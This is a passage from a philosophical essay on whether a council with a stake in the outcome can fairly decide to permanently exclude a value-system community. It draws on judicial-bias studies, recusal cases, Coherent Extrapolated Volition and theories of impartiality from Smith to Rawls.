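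Earlier researchers, however, mostly found effects of 5 to 20 points. Ash and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. They gathered nine earlier studies that used random or nearly random assignment. Small studies are imprecise, so without publication bias some should overestimate the effect and others underestimate it. Instead, the least precise studies reported the largest effects, and many results fell just past the usual threshold for statistical significance.

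Using a standard statistical correction, they estimated that a study with a positive but insignificant result was only 3% as likely to be published as one with a significant positive result. The correction reduced the average published effect from 0.24 standard deviations to 0.046. For an outcome as common as acquittal in the Indian data, about 18%, that is a drop from about 9 percentage points to less than 2. More than one researcher has since told them about abandoning a project on in-group bias after early results came out null.

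The corrected figure is rough because it rests on only nine studies. It is also an average over very different places, and the researchers do not think it shows that the published studies are wrong. One of the nine found that judges in Louisiana treated juveniles from their own group more harshly than others. Another, which covered 250,000 Texas cases and was the largest of its kind before the Indian study, found no gender bias and only marginal racial bias. The most natural reading is that judges show little in-group bias in ordinary cases, but that it can become large where the groups are in open conflict.

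*The lifecycle of judicial bias* (2026), a newer working paper also about India, describes bias as emerging through judges' experiences and spreading through their social interactions. Indian judges join the bench young, which makes it easier to study how their first years in the job shape them. Individual judges can have strong biases even when the average is close to zero. For example, Ash and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Indian judges exposed to communal riots in early childhood were more likely to deny bail. If colleagues do pick up bias from one another, a council whose members work together for decades may lose some of the variety it started with.

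### From courts to exclusion decisions

Nobody has measured bias in decisions about permanent exclusion, so applying any of these figures to the council is an inference. There are good reasons to think the figures understate the problem. The judges in these studies applied existing law, most had years of legal training, and many knew that a higher court could reverse them. The council might have none of these safeguards. In the experiment by Kahan and colleagues, judges resisted the influence of their politics only on questions of legal interpretation. Whether B's settlements would harm the children born there is much more like the questions about climate change and marijuana, on which the judges were as divided as everyone else.

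The council's members might also have more to gain than judges do. Ash and colleagues suggest that Indian judges show little favouritism partly because they gain almost nothing when an outsider is punished. They contrast this with Indian elections, which only one party can win, and where the identity of election workers had a large effect on vote counts. If C gets every star that B does not, the council's decision looks more like the election.

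People with something to gain also read the evidence differently, often without noticing. In experiments by the economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues, participants read the same file from a lawsuit and guessed what a judge would award. Those playing the plaintiff guessed higher than those playing the defendant, even though they could earn money for an accurate guess. This is called self-serving bias. The two sides disagreed less when they learned their roles only after reading the file. The participants were not trained judges, but the result is a problem for the council because its members would know which side they were on long before they heard any evidence about B.

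But the large estimates are probably due in part to publication bias, and council members making one momentous decision in public might take far more care than a judge with hundreds of petty claims to get through. It would be a mistake to estimate the bias by adding something to the Israeli figure for the missing appeals. The direction of the inference seems reasonable to me only as a default, and the size of the bias is unknown.

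Even an impartial council would struggle to convince B that it was impartial. About three-quarters of Americans believe that judges decide according to their personal political views, and Kahan and colleagues argue that people without legal training will often see partisanship in a ruling that judges of every outlook would accept. B could not easily check whether its suspicion was right, either. The usual test compares judges from different groups, and if B has no seats on the council, there are no B judges to compare with A's and C's.

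## Recusal, and what happens when nobody is left to judge

B could ask the judges it distrusts to withdraw, which lawyers call recusal. If C's delegate stands to gain every star that B does not get, she should step aside. But this helps B only if her replacement has less at stake, so B gains nothing if C sends her deputy instead.

### When a replacement exists

In November 1998 five judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by three to two that Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, had no immunity from arrest and extradition to Spain. Amnesty International, the human rights group, had joined the case to argue against him. Pinochet's lawyers then learned that Lord Hoffmann, one of the majority, was an unpaid director and chairman of a charity that carried out part of Amnesty's work. A second panel of judges set the ruling aside and gave its reasons in January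 1999.

Nobody had shown that Hoffmann was biased, and he had no money at stake. The second panel held that the law automatically disqualifies a judge who is involved, together with one of the parties, in promoting a cause that the decision would advance. This comes closer than the American cases to treating values as a stake. But Hoffmann's position in the organisation disqualified him, and a judge who merely admired Amnesty could have sat. By the same rule, a council member would have to withdraw for running A's campaign for free movement, but not for merely agreeing with it.

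Seven judges who had not sat the first time then reheard the appeal. In March 1999 they ruled by six to one that the extradition could go ahead, but only for torture committed after Britain ratified the UN convention against torture in late 1988, which removed most of the charges. Recusal delayed the decision by about four months and produced a noticeably different result. It worked because the House of Lords had other judges with no ties to Amnesty.

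### When every judge has the same stake

No federal judge without a financial stake was available to hear *United States v. Will* (1980), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the pay of the whole federal judiciary. The U.S. Constitution forbids Congress to reduce federal judges' pay while they are in office. Alexander Hamilton defended this protection by arguing that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will."

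In 1975 Congress gave judges, its own members and senior officials the same yearly cost-of-living rise as other federal employees, taking effect each October. They received the first rise, but in each of the next four years Congress passed a law to stop or cut that year's rise. A group of trial judges sued on behalf of their colleagues across the country.

| Rise due | Size of the rise | When the law blocking or cutting it was signed | Supreme Court's ruling |
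|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | 4.8% | 1 October 1976, after the rise took effect at the start of that day | Unconstitutional |
| October 1977 | 7.1% | 11 July 1977 | Valid |
| October 1978 | 5.5% | 30 September 1978 | Valid |
| October 1979 | 12.9%, which the law cut to 5.5% | 12 October 1979 | Unconstitutional |

The trial court gave the suit over the first two years to a judge with less of a stake, who had taken office too late to be one of the claimants. He ruled for the judges. He also heard a second suit, over the last two years, and ruled for the judges again, although by then he belonged to one of the groups that were suing.

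The problem was worse on appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court. The federal disqualification statute covers financial interests, and every justice had one. Another statute lets the Chief Justice send some appeals to a lower court when too few justices can sit, but the appeal judges had a financial interest too. The government and the claimants agreed that the justices could hear the case anyway. Chief Justice Warren Burger thought the matter was sensitive enough to need a full explanation, which he gave in the opinion printed in *United States Reports Volume 449* (1982).

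Burger relied on the rule of necessity, which lets judges hear a case when every available judge would otherwise have to withdraw. He traced it to 1430, when an English court allowed the Chancellor of Oxford to judge his own case because nobody had the power to appoint another judge. A seventeenth-century digest of English law stated that if someone sued all the judges of a court in that court, "by necessity they shall be their own Judges." Burger found no sign that Congress had meant to abolish the rule. Its committees had assumed throughout that another judge would replace any who withdrew. He argued that without the rule, the claimants would have no court to go to and the public would get no answer to a question that affected the independence of its judges.

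A closer precedent was *Evans v. Gore* (1920), in which a federal judge objected to paying income tax on his salary. The justices said they regretted having to decide a question in which they had a personal interest, but the judge had no other court to appeal to. They ruled that the tax was an unconstitutional cut in his pay.

In *Will* the justices ruled partly against their own financial interest. They held that a raise becomes part of a judge's pay only when it takes effect, so Congress may cancel it up to the day before. The judges therefore won on two years and lost on two. Upholding the 1977 law alone cost each associate justice, who earned $72,000 that year, about $5,100 a year. The trial judge, who had less at stake in the first suit, had given the claimants everything they asked for.

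This is mildly reassuring, but it is one case, and the justices knew that Congress and the press were watching. People who decide their own pay in public may even set it too low, as Roger Sherman worried members of Congress would at the convention that drafted the American constitution. *Evans* is less reassuring, because the justices gave judges an exemption that other taxpayers did not have. The Court abandoned that position in 1939, and judges have paid income tax since.

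### Vermeule's case against the maxim

*Will* is one of Vermeule's main examples of how easily the law sets the maxim aside. He argues that some violations are unavoidable and that others have benefits that outweigh their harms.

His argument that some are unavoidable begins with *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816). State officials feared that if federal courts could overrule state courts on federal law, federal judges would extend their own power. Justice Joseph Story replied that the final right to decide "must rest somewhere". Either federal or state judges would have the last word on the limits of their own power. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron generalizes the point. Unless appeals go on for ever, some person or institution will make the final decision, and in effect rule on whether their own view is acceptable.

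Vermeule adds that dividing the final authority to interpret the constitution does not help, and describes it as putting "several foxes in charge of several henhouses". If a legislature and a court could each interpret the constitution for themselves, and neither could bind the other, each would still be judging its own powers.

The last-word argument is sound, but it shows only that a body with the last word must judge its own authority. A supreme court can have the last word on a boundary dispute between two farmers without owning any of the field. Any final council would likewise have to decide how far its power over B extends, but that doesn't explain why C's delegates, who want B's stars, should be on it.

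Vermeule also notes that an impartial body may be possible in principle, but the people who would have to create it may prefer a biased one. In 2011 Arizona's Republican governor and state senate dismissed the chair of the independent commission that drew the state's election districts. The governor had accused the chair of favouring Democrats. A and C could similarly dismiss members of any independent panel they set up to judge B.

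Other violations are avoidable, but Vermeule thinks the law is often right to accept them for the sake of something else:

- Expertise. People with a stake have the most reason to learn about a subject. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) the Supreme Court let a state medical board investigate doctors and then judge them, an arrangement much like the one Coke condemned in Bonham's case.
- Independence. The drafters of the American constitution disliked letting Congress set its own pay, but they thought it more dangerous to let the states pay its members and so control them.
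- Energy, meaning the motivation and speed to act. The president can pardon traitors, even though they might be his own agents, because a quick offer of pardon may end a rebellion before a legislature could meet.

Impartial judges also cost money. The early rounds of local tennis tournaments have no referees, and each player calls the balls that land on her own side. The players have some reason to be fair, since an opponent can answer a bad call with another. Vermeule points out that this breaks down late in the match, when few points remain in which to retaliate. An exclusion decision resembles the last point of a match, because B will have no later chance to retaliate against A and C.

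The three trade-offs also apply unevenly to the council. It does need expertise, since outsiders might know very little about life in B's settlements. Energy is a weaker excuse, because it is valuable when a government might do too little, and few people would worry that the council was too slow to permanently exclude value systems.

For Vermeule, removing interested judges is only one precaution, and another may offer more protection with fewer drawbacks. For example, each house of Congress can expel its own members, which could tempt the majority to get rid of its opponents. The Constitution leaves the decision to the house but requires a two-thirds vote. The council could also set a high threshold for exclusion, although this would not help B if nearly every member came from A or C.

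### Could the case go unheard?

Vermeule doubts that the rule of necessity is needed. If nobody can hear a case without judging their own cause, perhaps nobody should hear it. He argues that federal courts have no absolute duty to decide of the kind the Supreme Court has described, because they decline to hear cases for many other reasons. It is also not obvious that the judges in *Will* had a right to a court that was bound to be biased in their favour. The best defence of the rule he can find is that such lawsuits protect judges from politicians who might punish them through their pay.

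He is right that a court can decline to rule, but doing so preserves the status quo, which usually benefits somebody. Refusing would not have been neutral in *Will*. If no court had heard the judges' case, all four pay laws would have stood, as if Congress had won.

Canada has tried to make the stake smaller instead. In 1997 its Supreme Court held that governments must refer the question to an independent commission before changing judges' pay. For federal judges, the judiciary nominates one member of the commission, the government nominates another, and those two nominate the chair. The government may reject the commission's recommendations, but it has to give reasons. Judges still have the last word if those reasons are challenged in court, but they decide only whether the reasons are rational and don't set the salaries themselves.

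### When may an interested council decide?

*Will* and Vermeule's doubts about it suggest questions the council should answer before claiming that it has no choice but to judge B.

1. Are all the possible judges equally interested? Necessity is an excuse only when there is no replacement with less of a stake. It isn't enough for C's delegates to show that everyone holds some values. Communities D and E, which care mainly about the dates of their feasts, may have an opinion about B too, but they would not get B's stars.
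2. Can the council split the question? It could first rule that any stars it refuses to B will stay empty. C's delegates would then have much less to gain from the other question, whether B's settlements would wrong the children born there.
3. Can the decision wait? A court can award back pay years later, and most stars will still be there in a thousand years. Children who are already growing up in a settlement can't wait that long. But the council could make a temporary rule for existing settlements without deciding whether B has any place in the long-term future.
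4. Does waiting favour anyone? If A and C may keep settling while B's claim is pending, they have every reason to prolong the hearing, and B may win only when there is nothing left to share. A fairer postponement would stop all three from expanding, or let each expand by the same amount.

If the council finds that everyone has the same stake, and that it can neither split the question nor fairly postpone it, it has a good claim to necessity. Such claims will probably be rare for permanent exclusions, because a temporary measure can deal with most emergencies. A group that would use its first star to build weapons against the others is a harder case than B, but even then the council could refuse it the star now and review the refusal later.

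### Can the builders of AI recuse themselves?

The builders of a very powerful AI might one day be in the council's position without having been appointed. Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, thinks a small group may have to act to prevent a catastrophe but should not directly decide how the future goes. He asks such a group to make the world safe and then, in effect, recuse itself. It would hand the larger question to a process that leaves room for moral growth, so that the group does not shape the result itself.

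The best-known proposal for such a process is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for one of two boxes, not knowing that the diamond is in the other. Someone who wants to help Fred will consider what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this choice Fred's volition, and calls working it out extrapolation. He proposes that an AI extrapolate the volition of all humanity by estimating what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. The AI would then act where the resulting wishes agree.

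Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, not just on how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and confused preference of 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. He was already unsure about these rules, and said in the same paper that they might not belong in the starting design. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and do no harm. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he says that where wishes lead to several different end points, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose between them itself. For B, this might mean postponing a verdict.

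Yudkowsky would give the builders no larger vote than anyone else, since he considers them "ordinary shmucks" who haven't earned one. But extrapolated humanity, which would judge in their place, isn't disinterested either, because it includes all the living supporters of A, B and C. The proposal spreads the decision over many interested judges, each with a tiny share of the power.

The builders would also find it hard to withdraw completely. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, imagines ancient Greeks who build such an AI and look at its plan before letting it act. They are horrified that the plan includes no glorious deaths in battle, and are tempted to overrule it. If they refuse to look, to avoid that temptation, they may miss a technical fault that destroys the world. One suggested compromise is to let a single person look and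 tell the builders only "proceed" or "stop".

A second difficulty is that most people, say 90%, might want a world in which they could own and hurt artificial people, even after extrapolation. The same account therefore suggests giving the builders a veto. After extrapolating everyone, the AI extrapolates only those who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and checks whether they would find the first result too horrible to allow. If they would, it tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to. If the contributors would reject the second result too, the AI shuts down.

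This is much less than full recusal. The contributors can't write the outcome, but they can block it twice, and the second attempt excludes some values. Arbital's defence is that fairness does not oblige people to run a machine they would regret building: "Our own power may not be used against us". That is a reasonable limit on recusal, and most people would want someone to be able to stop a world of slaves. But B's members would notice that if A's friends had built the AI, they could use the same veto against B.

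### Is choosing the process a choice of values?

Critics object that the builders don't really step aside, because whoever decides how to combine people's wishes is still deciding what the AI will do. The details of the proposal support them. For example, it counts everyone now alive, including young children and people who have never heard of AI, but not the dead, other animals or people not yet born. Arbital defends this as a simple and obvious line on which people could agree, arguing that the dead can't complain and the living can choose to take animals into account.

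A commenter on the same page says the line is not obvious, since someone might equally argue for counting all humans who have ever lived, every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, or the people who would have been born later. A rich person might want votes to depend on present influence. The commenter also doubts that equal votes would remove the reasons researchers, investors and regulators have to fight, since almost all of them would lose much of their influence. The line also leaves out most of the digital minds that matter under C and the children whose freedom was the main reason for refusing B, because they do not exist yet.

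Small technical choices can matter just as much. One proposed procedure reconciles people's extrapolated wishes through bargaining, and if the bargaining fails, a lottery makes one person dictator. Suppose that, as dictator, 99% of people would produce a world worth +1 to everyone else, while 1% would create a hell worth −100. The lottery is worth 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01 to an ordinary person, which is worse than getting nothing. The cruel 1% could demand all the resources in the universe in return for not hurting anyone, and the rest would do better to accept than to risk the lottery. In 2023, Yudkowsky acknowledged that a critic, Thomas Cederborg, was right about this and that it was reason enough not to start from such a lottery.

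Defenders reply that a choice that reflects the builders' values can still be less selfish than others. Even if every procedure favours someone, it doesn't follow that the builders might as well make themselves emperors. Arbital draws a comparison with two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither wants an AI that simply assumes the other's figure, but both could accept one that works out the answer from the evidence. Agreement is easier before anyone has seen the result. This is an argument for veil rules, which hide from judges what they stand to gain, rather than for conflict-of-interest rules, which remove the judges who would gain.

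The reply refutes the claim that all procedures are equally partial, because builders who ask what everyone would want keep much less control than builders who write down their own values. But A and B may not agree on what counts as moral growth, whereas the physicists already agree on what counts as evidence. B's founders may believe that people who live among outsiders become worse judges of how to live. For them, asking what people would want after growing up together assumes much of A's position. The builders could invite B to help define growth, but they would still have to decide how much B's objections should count.

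## Can there be an impartial moral standpoint?

B's founders might object to more than one definition of moral growth. They might say that nobody could ever judge impartially between A, B and C. If they mean that an impartial standpoint makes no sense, the council should stop aiming for one. If they mean that it makes sense but human beings can't reach it, the council could still try to get closer. If they mean that what people call impartiality is really one culture's outlook, aiming for it would harm B, because A's opinions would win while appearing neutral.

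### Three versions of the ideal

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), compared moral judgment to eyesight. From his desk, a huge landscape of woods and mountains looked no bigger than the window, and he could compare their sizes only by imagining himself somewhere else. Similarly, he thought, a small gain of our own looks bigger than a stranger's greatest concern. To correct this, we have to look at both interests "with the eyes of a third person" who has no particular connection with either of us. Smith called this imagined person the impartial spectator.

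The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had a more abstract ideal. In *The Methods of Ethics* he held that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He concluded that a reasonable person aims at everyone's total good.

These two standpoints can give different answers. Smith thought a poor man must not steal from a rich one, even if the poor man would gain far more than the rich man would lose. Sidgwick could object to the theft only because of its wider effects. On the council, Sidgwick would give a lot of weight to C's argument that it can run more happy minds on each star. Smith's spectator would probably ask first whether C was taking something B had an equal claim to.

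The American philosopher Thomas Nagel treated objectivity as a method. A person steps back from her own point of view and forms a picture of the world in which that point of view is only one part. She can then repeat the step. Nagel called the end point "the view from nowhere", which became the title of his 1986 book. He had already argued in *The limits of objectivity* (1980) that the method works well in physics but runs into trouble with minds and values. Some reasons still hold after a person steps back. Everyone has some reason to want a headache to stop, no matter whose it is. But if a woman badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, she has a reason to climb it, while strangers have very little reason to help her.

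A child's misery in one of B's settlements is like the headache, because anyone could object to it. The founders' wish that their way of life last forever is more like the wish to climb Kilimanjaro. A's wish for a universe full of free choice may also be like that, at least where nobody yet exists to miss having a choice. If Nagel is right, the council has a strong impartial reason to care how people fare in each society, and a much weaker one to care which value system wins. Many believers would reject this, because they think the survival of a true value matters to everyone.

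### Several impartial answers

Amartya Sen's *The idea of justice* (2009) describes three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it. Bob is so poor that he has no other toys. Carla spent months making it. Nobody disputes these facts. A utilitarian will probably lean towards Anne, an economic egalitarian towards Bob and a libertarian towards Carla, and each may think the answer obvious.

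Each child has something to gain, but a stranger with nothing to gain could make any of the three arguments. Sen concludes that several principles can survive impartial scrutiny and still conflict. The council would face a similar choice. C would get the most out of a new star, B has the least territory, and whoever built the ships can claim what the ships reach.

So if an impartial standpoint has to produce a single answer, there may be no such thing. This incoherence is fairly limited, because impartiality would still rule out some arguments, such as C's claim that it should have the star because it is C. A convinced utilitarian can reply that two of the three children are wrong, and the example doesn't refute him. But he would need a reason other than impartiality to show which two.

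### Can anyone act from such a standpoint?

The British philosopher Bernard Williams made a deeper objection, using the example of George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. Someone offers George a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and work faster. If we add up everyone's good, it seems George should accept. Williams thought this treated George's convictions as one more item in the sum, when they are what George's life is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to see how moral theory could avoid alienating people from their deepest values.

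The general argument goes roughly like this:

1. People's reasons for acting come from what they care about, and their deepest commitments are part of who they are.
2. To take the impartial standpoint, a person must give her own commitments no more weight than anyone else's.
3. Someone who really did this would have stepped outside everything that gives her a reason to decide one way or the other.
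4. So nobody can decide anything from that standpoint.

In *The point of view of the universe* (2009), an essay on Sidgwick, Williams added that the ideal separates a person's theory from her character. People may do more good if they love their friends without calculating, so a follower of Sidgwick may have to avoid thinking about the theory most of the time, or hide it from the public. A council that worked this way might give B reasons that were not its real ones.

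The best-known reply is from Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, who distinguished first-order impartiality, which means treating everyone alike in daily life, from second-order impartiality, which means living under rules that people could accept whichever side they were on. Such rules can allow parents to favour their own children. According to Times Higher Education's *Liberty, neutrality, equity*, a review of his *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), Barry argued that familiar objections to act utilitarianism, the view that each act should produce the most good overall, do not apply to his theory. On his view, A's delegates could go on loving freedom as long as they judged B by rules they could defend to B.

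Premise 3 also looks too strong. Nagel, in *Equality and Partiality* (1991), held that each person has both a personal and an impersonal standpoint. If so, a delegate can take a stranger's claim seriously without stepping outside herself, because concern for strangers is already part of what motivates her. Williams gives good reason to doubt that anyone could live entirely from the impersonal standpoint, but this is a much bigger problem for Sidgwick than for a judge who has to be impartial only at work.

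Nagel did not think this solved the political problem. A legitimate system has to satisfy both standpoints, and when one side would lose too much, at least one side may be able to reasonably reject any arrangement. A permanent exclusion could easily be such a case. B's members can pay taxes to a government they dislike, but accepting the end of their way of life would mean giving up the kind of commitment Williams had in mind. Williams's objection therefore seems stronger against expecting B to accept the verdict than against letting A's delegates judge.

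Barry's theory might also protect B more directly. He let citizens vote according to their own ideas of the good life, but did not let them build those ideas into a constitution, because he thought no such idea was certain enough. A permanent exclusion is more like a constitution than an ordinary vote. B's founders, who have no doubts about their own way of life, might find this defence insulting, though it would restrain A as well. A could still argue that B's settlements hurt children, as long as the argument didn't depend on A's idea of a good life.

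Barry admitted that a theory of this kind can't make anyone behave justly. *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, a review article by Cross (2001), opens with a passage in which Barry calls it "an absurd demand" that a theory should force people to be just whatever their beliefs or inclinations. So if C's delegates don't care whether they can justify themselves to B, Barry's rules will not motivate them.

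### Whose view passes for impartial?

The American political theorist Iris Marion Young thought that the ideal of impartiality did harm even when people pursued it sincerely. Her 1990 chapter, translated into Portuguese as *O ideal da imparcialidade e o público cívico* (2012), opens by describing judges sitting behind a table that keeps them at a distance from both parties.

Young argued that to be fully impartial, a reasoner would have to set aside the details of the situation, her own feelings and her membership of any group, which nobody can do. The view she reaches by trying still reflects somebody's experience, usually that of the groups that run the courts and the government. Because this experience is treated as neutral, anyone who disagrees looks like a special interest. Young concluded that the ideal of impartiality suppresses differences between people and hides the power of dominant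 groups.

On the council, for example, A's delegates might describe the freedom to leave as a minimum condition for any decent society, but describe the belief that children belong to their community as "B's position". Both are views about what adults owe to children. If the delegates all grew up in A, they may not notice that they are taking the first view for granted and requiring proof of the second.

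This is a convincing warning about people who say they have reached impartiality, but a weaker argument against trying to reach it. If the dominant group's view unfairly counts for more than everyone else's, the fault is partiality. Young herself accepted that moral thinking requires some distance from one's own impulses and interests, but she rejected a standpoint that excludes everything particular. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, she criticised the idea that citizens must put aside their local loyalties to deliberate together.

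Young's position is closer to Smith's than it first appears, since Smith's judge also has to imagine herself in other people's situations. The main difference is that Young wanted those people to be present. She seems right about B, because A's delegates may be willing to imagine life in a closed religious settlement but do it very badly.

### Do standards belong to traditions?

Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher, raised a problem that would remain even if everyone were present. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* describes two of his later books as examining the role that traditions play in judgments of truth and falsity. His argument, applied to judges, is roughly this:

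1. To choose between value systems, a judge needs standards of justice and of good reasoning.
2. People acquire such standards from a tradition that has developed them over time.
3. There are no standards outside all traditions. Liberalism, which presents itself as neutral, is another tradition.
4. So every judge applies the standards of one party, or those of some third tradition that neither party has accepted.

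The flute example is some evidence that this division is too neat. Anne's, Bob's and Carla's arguments all have supporters within a single society, and versions of each are familiar in many others. Sen points out that right-wing libertarians and left-wing Marxists can both support a right to the fruits of one's labour. Even people who value impartiality disagree about what it requires. Cottingham (1998), in *Impartiality*, notes that the tradition stemming from Kant tends to leave open how much partiality is allowed. If A and B each contain several schools of thought, some members of A may share standards with some members of B.

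MacIntyre thought traditions can sometimes be compared, because a tradition can fail by its own standards, and its members may then find that a rival explains the failure better than they can. Suppose B's founders promise that children who cannot leave will grow up devout and content, but three generations turn out miserable. Some of B's members might decide that A had understood the problem all along.

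This answer is promising, but it depends on giving B time. A council that excluded B now would never learn whether B's members would have changed their minds, or whether A could have learned something from them. MacIntyre's account is therefore a better argument against a permanent verdict than against judging B at all.

### Which outsider could correct the council?

To counter local prejudice, Sen proposes what he calls open impartiality, which takes in the views of people outside a group when judging its affairs. In closed impartiality, only the group's members judge, although they may not favour any one member. John Rawls imagined an original position in which people choose principles without knowing who they are, and Sen classes this as closed. *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (2025) rejects that reading of Rawls.

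Sen finds three faults in closed procedures, and the council could have all of them. Such procedures ignore outsiders whom the decision affects, such as B if B has no seat. They become incoherent when the decision changes who belongs to the group, as it would if C's share determined how many digital minds came to exist. They also leave the members' shared prejudices unchallenged.

Smith's example of a common prejudice was the killing of unwanted infants in ancient Greece. He thought the practice began among people too poor and endangered to feed their children, and that custom then kept it going in prosperous Athens, where even Plato and Aristotle defended it. Sagar (2025), in *Adam Smith, David Hume, and the Problem of Moral Relativism*, argues that this creates a problem for Smith's own theory that Smith never solves. People learn what to approve of from those around them, so an Athenian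 who consulted an imaginary spectator would probably have imagined another Athenian. Smith replied that no society could survive if its general conduct were as bad as its worst customs. Sagar answers that this still allows very serious differences.

A real outsider might have done better, but Greek families went on abandoning infants even after the geographer Strabo reported, about two thousand years ago, that the Egyptians raised every child born to them. It also matters who picks the outsiders. When the U.S. Supreme Court banned the execution of juvenile offenders in 2005, partly citing opinion abroad, Justice Scalia objected to being guided by "like-minded foreigners". Sen defends listening to foreign arguments, but the danger Scalia describes is real, because a council that wanted to exclude B could easily find outsiders who agreed.

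The council would have several kinds of outsider to choose from:

| Outsider | What she might correct | What she might miss |
|---|---|---|
| A member of D, the community that cares mainly about its feast days | A's belief that a strict religious upbringing makes people unhappy | She may agree with B that parents can commit their children for life |
| Someone who escaped from one of B's settlements | B's account of how content its members are | She may be unlike the people who stayed, and they can't come to answer her |
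| A historian of closed communities | Both sides' predictions about the third or fourth generation | She probably trained in A's universities |
| People born a thousand years later | Assumptions that everyone now alive shares | They will have grown up in a world that the council shaped |

The first three could testify before the vote. They would be more useful together, since they are unlikely to make the same mistakes, but none of them could point out an error that everyone alive makes. People born much later might, but only if they could still reconsider the decision.

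The council could hear outsiders and still not know when to believe them. In *Distant voices*, Fraser (2014) finds Sen ambivalent between cultural relativism and the belief in a common human essence. The council would need to settle this question before it could decide whether D's disagreement with A was a correction or just a difference. Bréban and Gilardone (2020) also question Sen's use of Smith, who placed the highest human court in each person's own conscience, so the delegates would still have to weigh the testimony themselves.

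They might not want to. Smith observed that in war "the partial spectator is at hand: the impartial one at a great distance". He thought that hostile factions were often worse than hostile nations, and that the few people who stay fair-minded have no influence because both parties despise them. But he thought impartiality was sometimes possible. A man might lose more sleep over losing his little finger than over an earthquake that killed a hundred million strangers in China, yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing them to save the finger. The court studies fit this fairly well, since the largest bias appeared during a violent conflict. An outsider would therefore help most if the council heard her before A and B became enemies.

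### Working with degrees of impartiality

The council can see that one judge is less partial than another without having a perfectly impartial standpoint. Sen illustrates the general point with someone choosing between a Picasso and a Dalí, who gets no help from learning that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world. Similarly, a council would be less partial about B's stars without C's delegates, even if all the remaining members had grown up in A.

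Members can also test their arguments by applying them to their own side. A's delegates say that B's children never agreed to live in a closed settlement. But A's children never agreed to grow up in A either, so consent at birth doesn't distinguish B from A. The delegates would need a different argument, probably that A's children can leave later. The test removes an argument that the delegates would never have accepted against themselves, though it doesn't show how much being able to leave matters.

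Finally, people with different principles can sometimes agree on a verdict. Sen's example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some critics condemned it because it lacked international agreement, others because it rested on bad information, because the public had been misled, or because of its results. They could all call it a mistake without ranking these reasons. The council could similarly exclude something only if every principle that survives scrutiny condemns it. This rule would exclude a group that wanted to create minds to torture them, since principles of welfare, rights and equality all condemn that. It probably would not exclude B, because someone who cared mainly about welfare might accept its settlements if the children turned out happy.

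Such a rule would make wrongful exclusions rarer, but agreement is good evidence only if the people who agree could have noticed the error. Plato and Aristotle disagreed about many things, but according to Smith, both defended killing infants. Later generations could reject that view because nobody had made it permanent.

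## Does Rawls's original position favour liberal individualism?

A's delegates can test an argument by applying it to their own side, but they still know which side that is. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999, first published in 1971) asks what principles people would agree on if none of them knew which side was theirs. He calls this imagined choice the original position, and the limit on what people know the veil of ignorance. Since the 1970s critics have objected that the original position favours liberal individualism, roughly the view that a good society leaves each person free to choose and pursue a plan of life. If they are right, putting the council behind the veil would decide the case against B before the council had heard it.

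### What the parties know and want

The parties represent the citizens of a single society and choose principles for its basic structure, which covers the constitution, the economy, property and the form of the family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that they compare theories from a list, two at a time, until everyone agrees on one, rather than inventing principles themselves. The agreement holds for ever, so it is more like an exclusion decision than an ordinary law.

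Behind the veil, a party doesn't know her class, race, sex, talents, generation or attitude to risk. She also doesn't know her conception of the good, which is Rawls's term for a person's idea of what makes a life worth living, including any religion. Nor does she know how rich her society is or anything about its history. But she knows economics, psychology and the other sciences, and she knows that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about religion and morality.

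The parties all have the same information, so the same arguments convince all of them. Rawls says one person picked at random could choose for everyone, and nobody can bargain. C's delegate could not hold out for more stars, since she would not know she came from C.

Each party tries to do as well as she can for the person she represents, as a trustee would, without envy or benevolence towards the others. But a trustee can't tell a good deal from a bad one without knowing what her client wants. Rawls's solution is primary goods, which he thinks people need whatever their plans are. These are rights and liberties, opportunities and powers of office, income and wealth, and the "social bases of self-respect", meaning whatever in a society lets its members feel that their lives are worth something. The parties assume they want more of these goods rather than less.

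Rawls argues that people in the original position would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and association. The second allows economic inequality only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the arrangement does as much as possible for the people at the bottom. Liberty has priority, so a society may not trade any of it for more wealth.

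Anyone can enter the original position alone, by leaving out every reason that depends on a fact hidden by the veil of ignorance. A's delegates could therefore try it during the hearing, though we would need experiments to find out how much it would change their verdict.

### The worst case or an equal chance

The economist John Harsanyi had published a similar idea in 1953, but it led him to utilitarianism. In an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he imagines someone choosing between capitalism and socialism who assumes she has the same chance of ending up in every social position. Unlike Rawls's parties, she may know everything about the people in each society, including what they want, but not which of them she will be. Harsanyi thinks she should choose the society with the highest expected utility. Because her chances are equal, a society's expected utility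 is the average utility of its members.

Rawls's parties follow the maximin rule. They compare the worst position under each option and choose the option where that position is best, without using probabilities.

Suppose A has 90 members and B has 10, and the council has to choose between two constitutions. The figures stand for how well each person would live.

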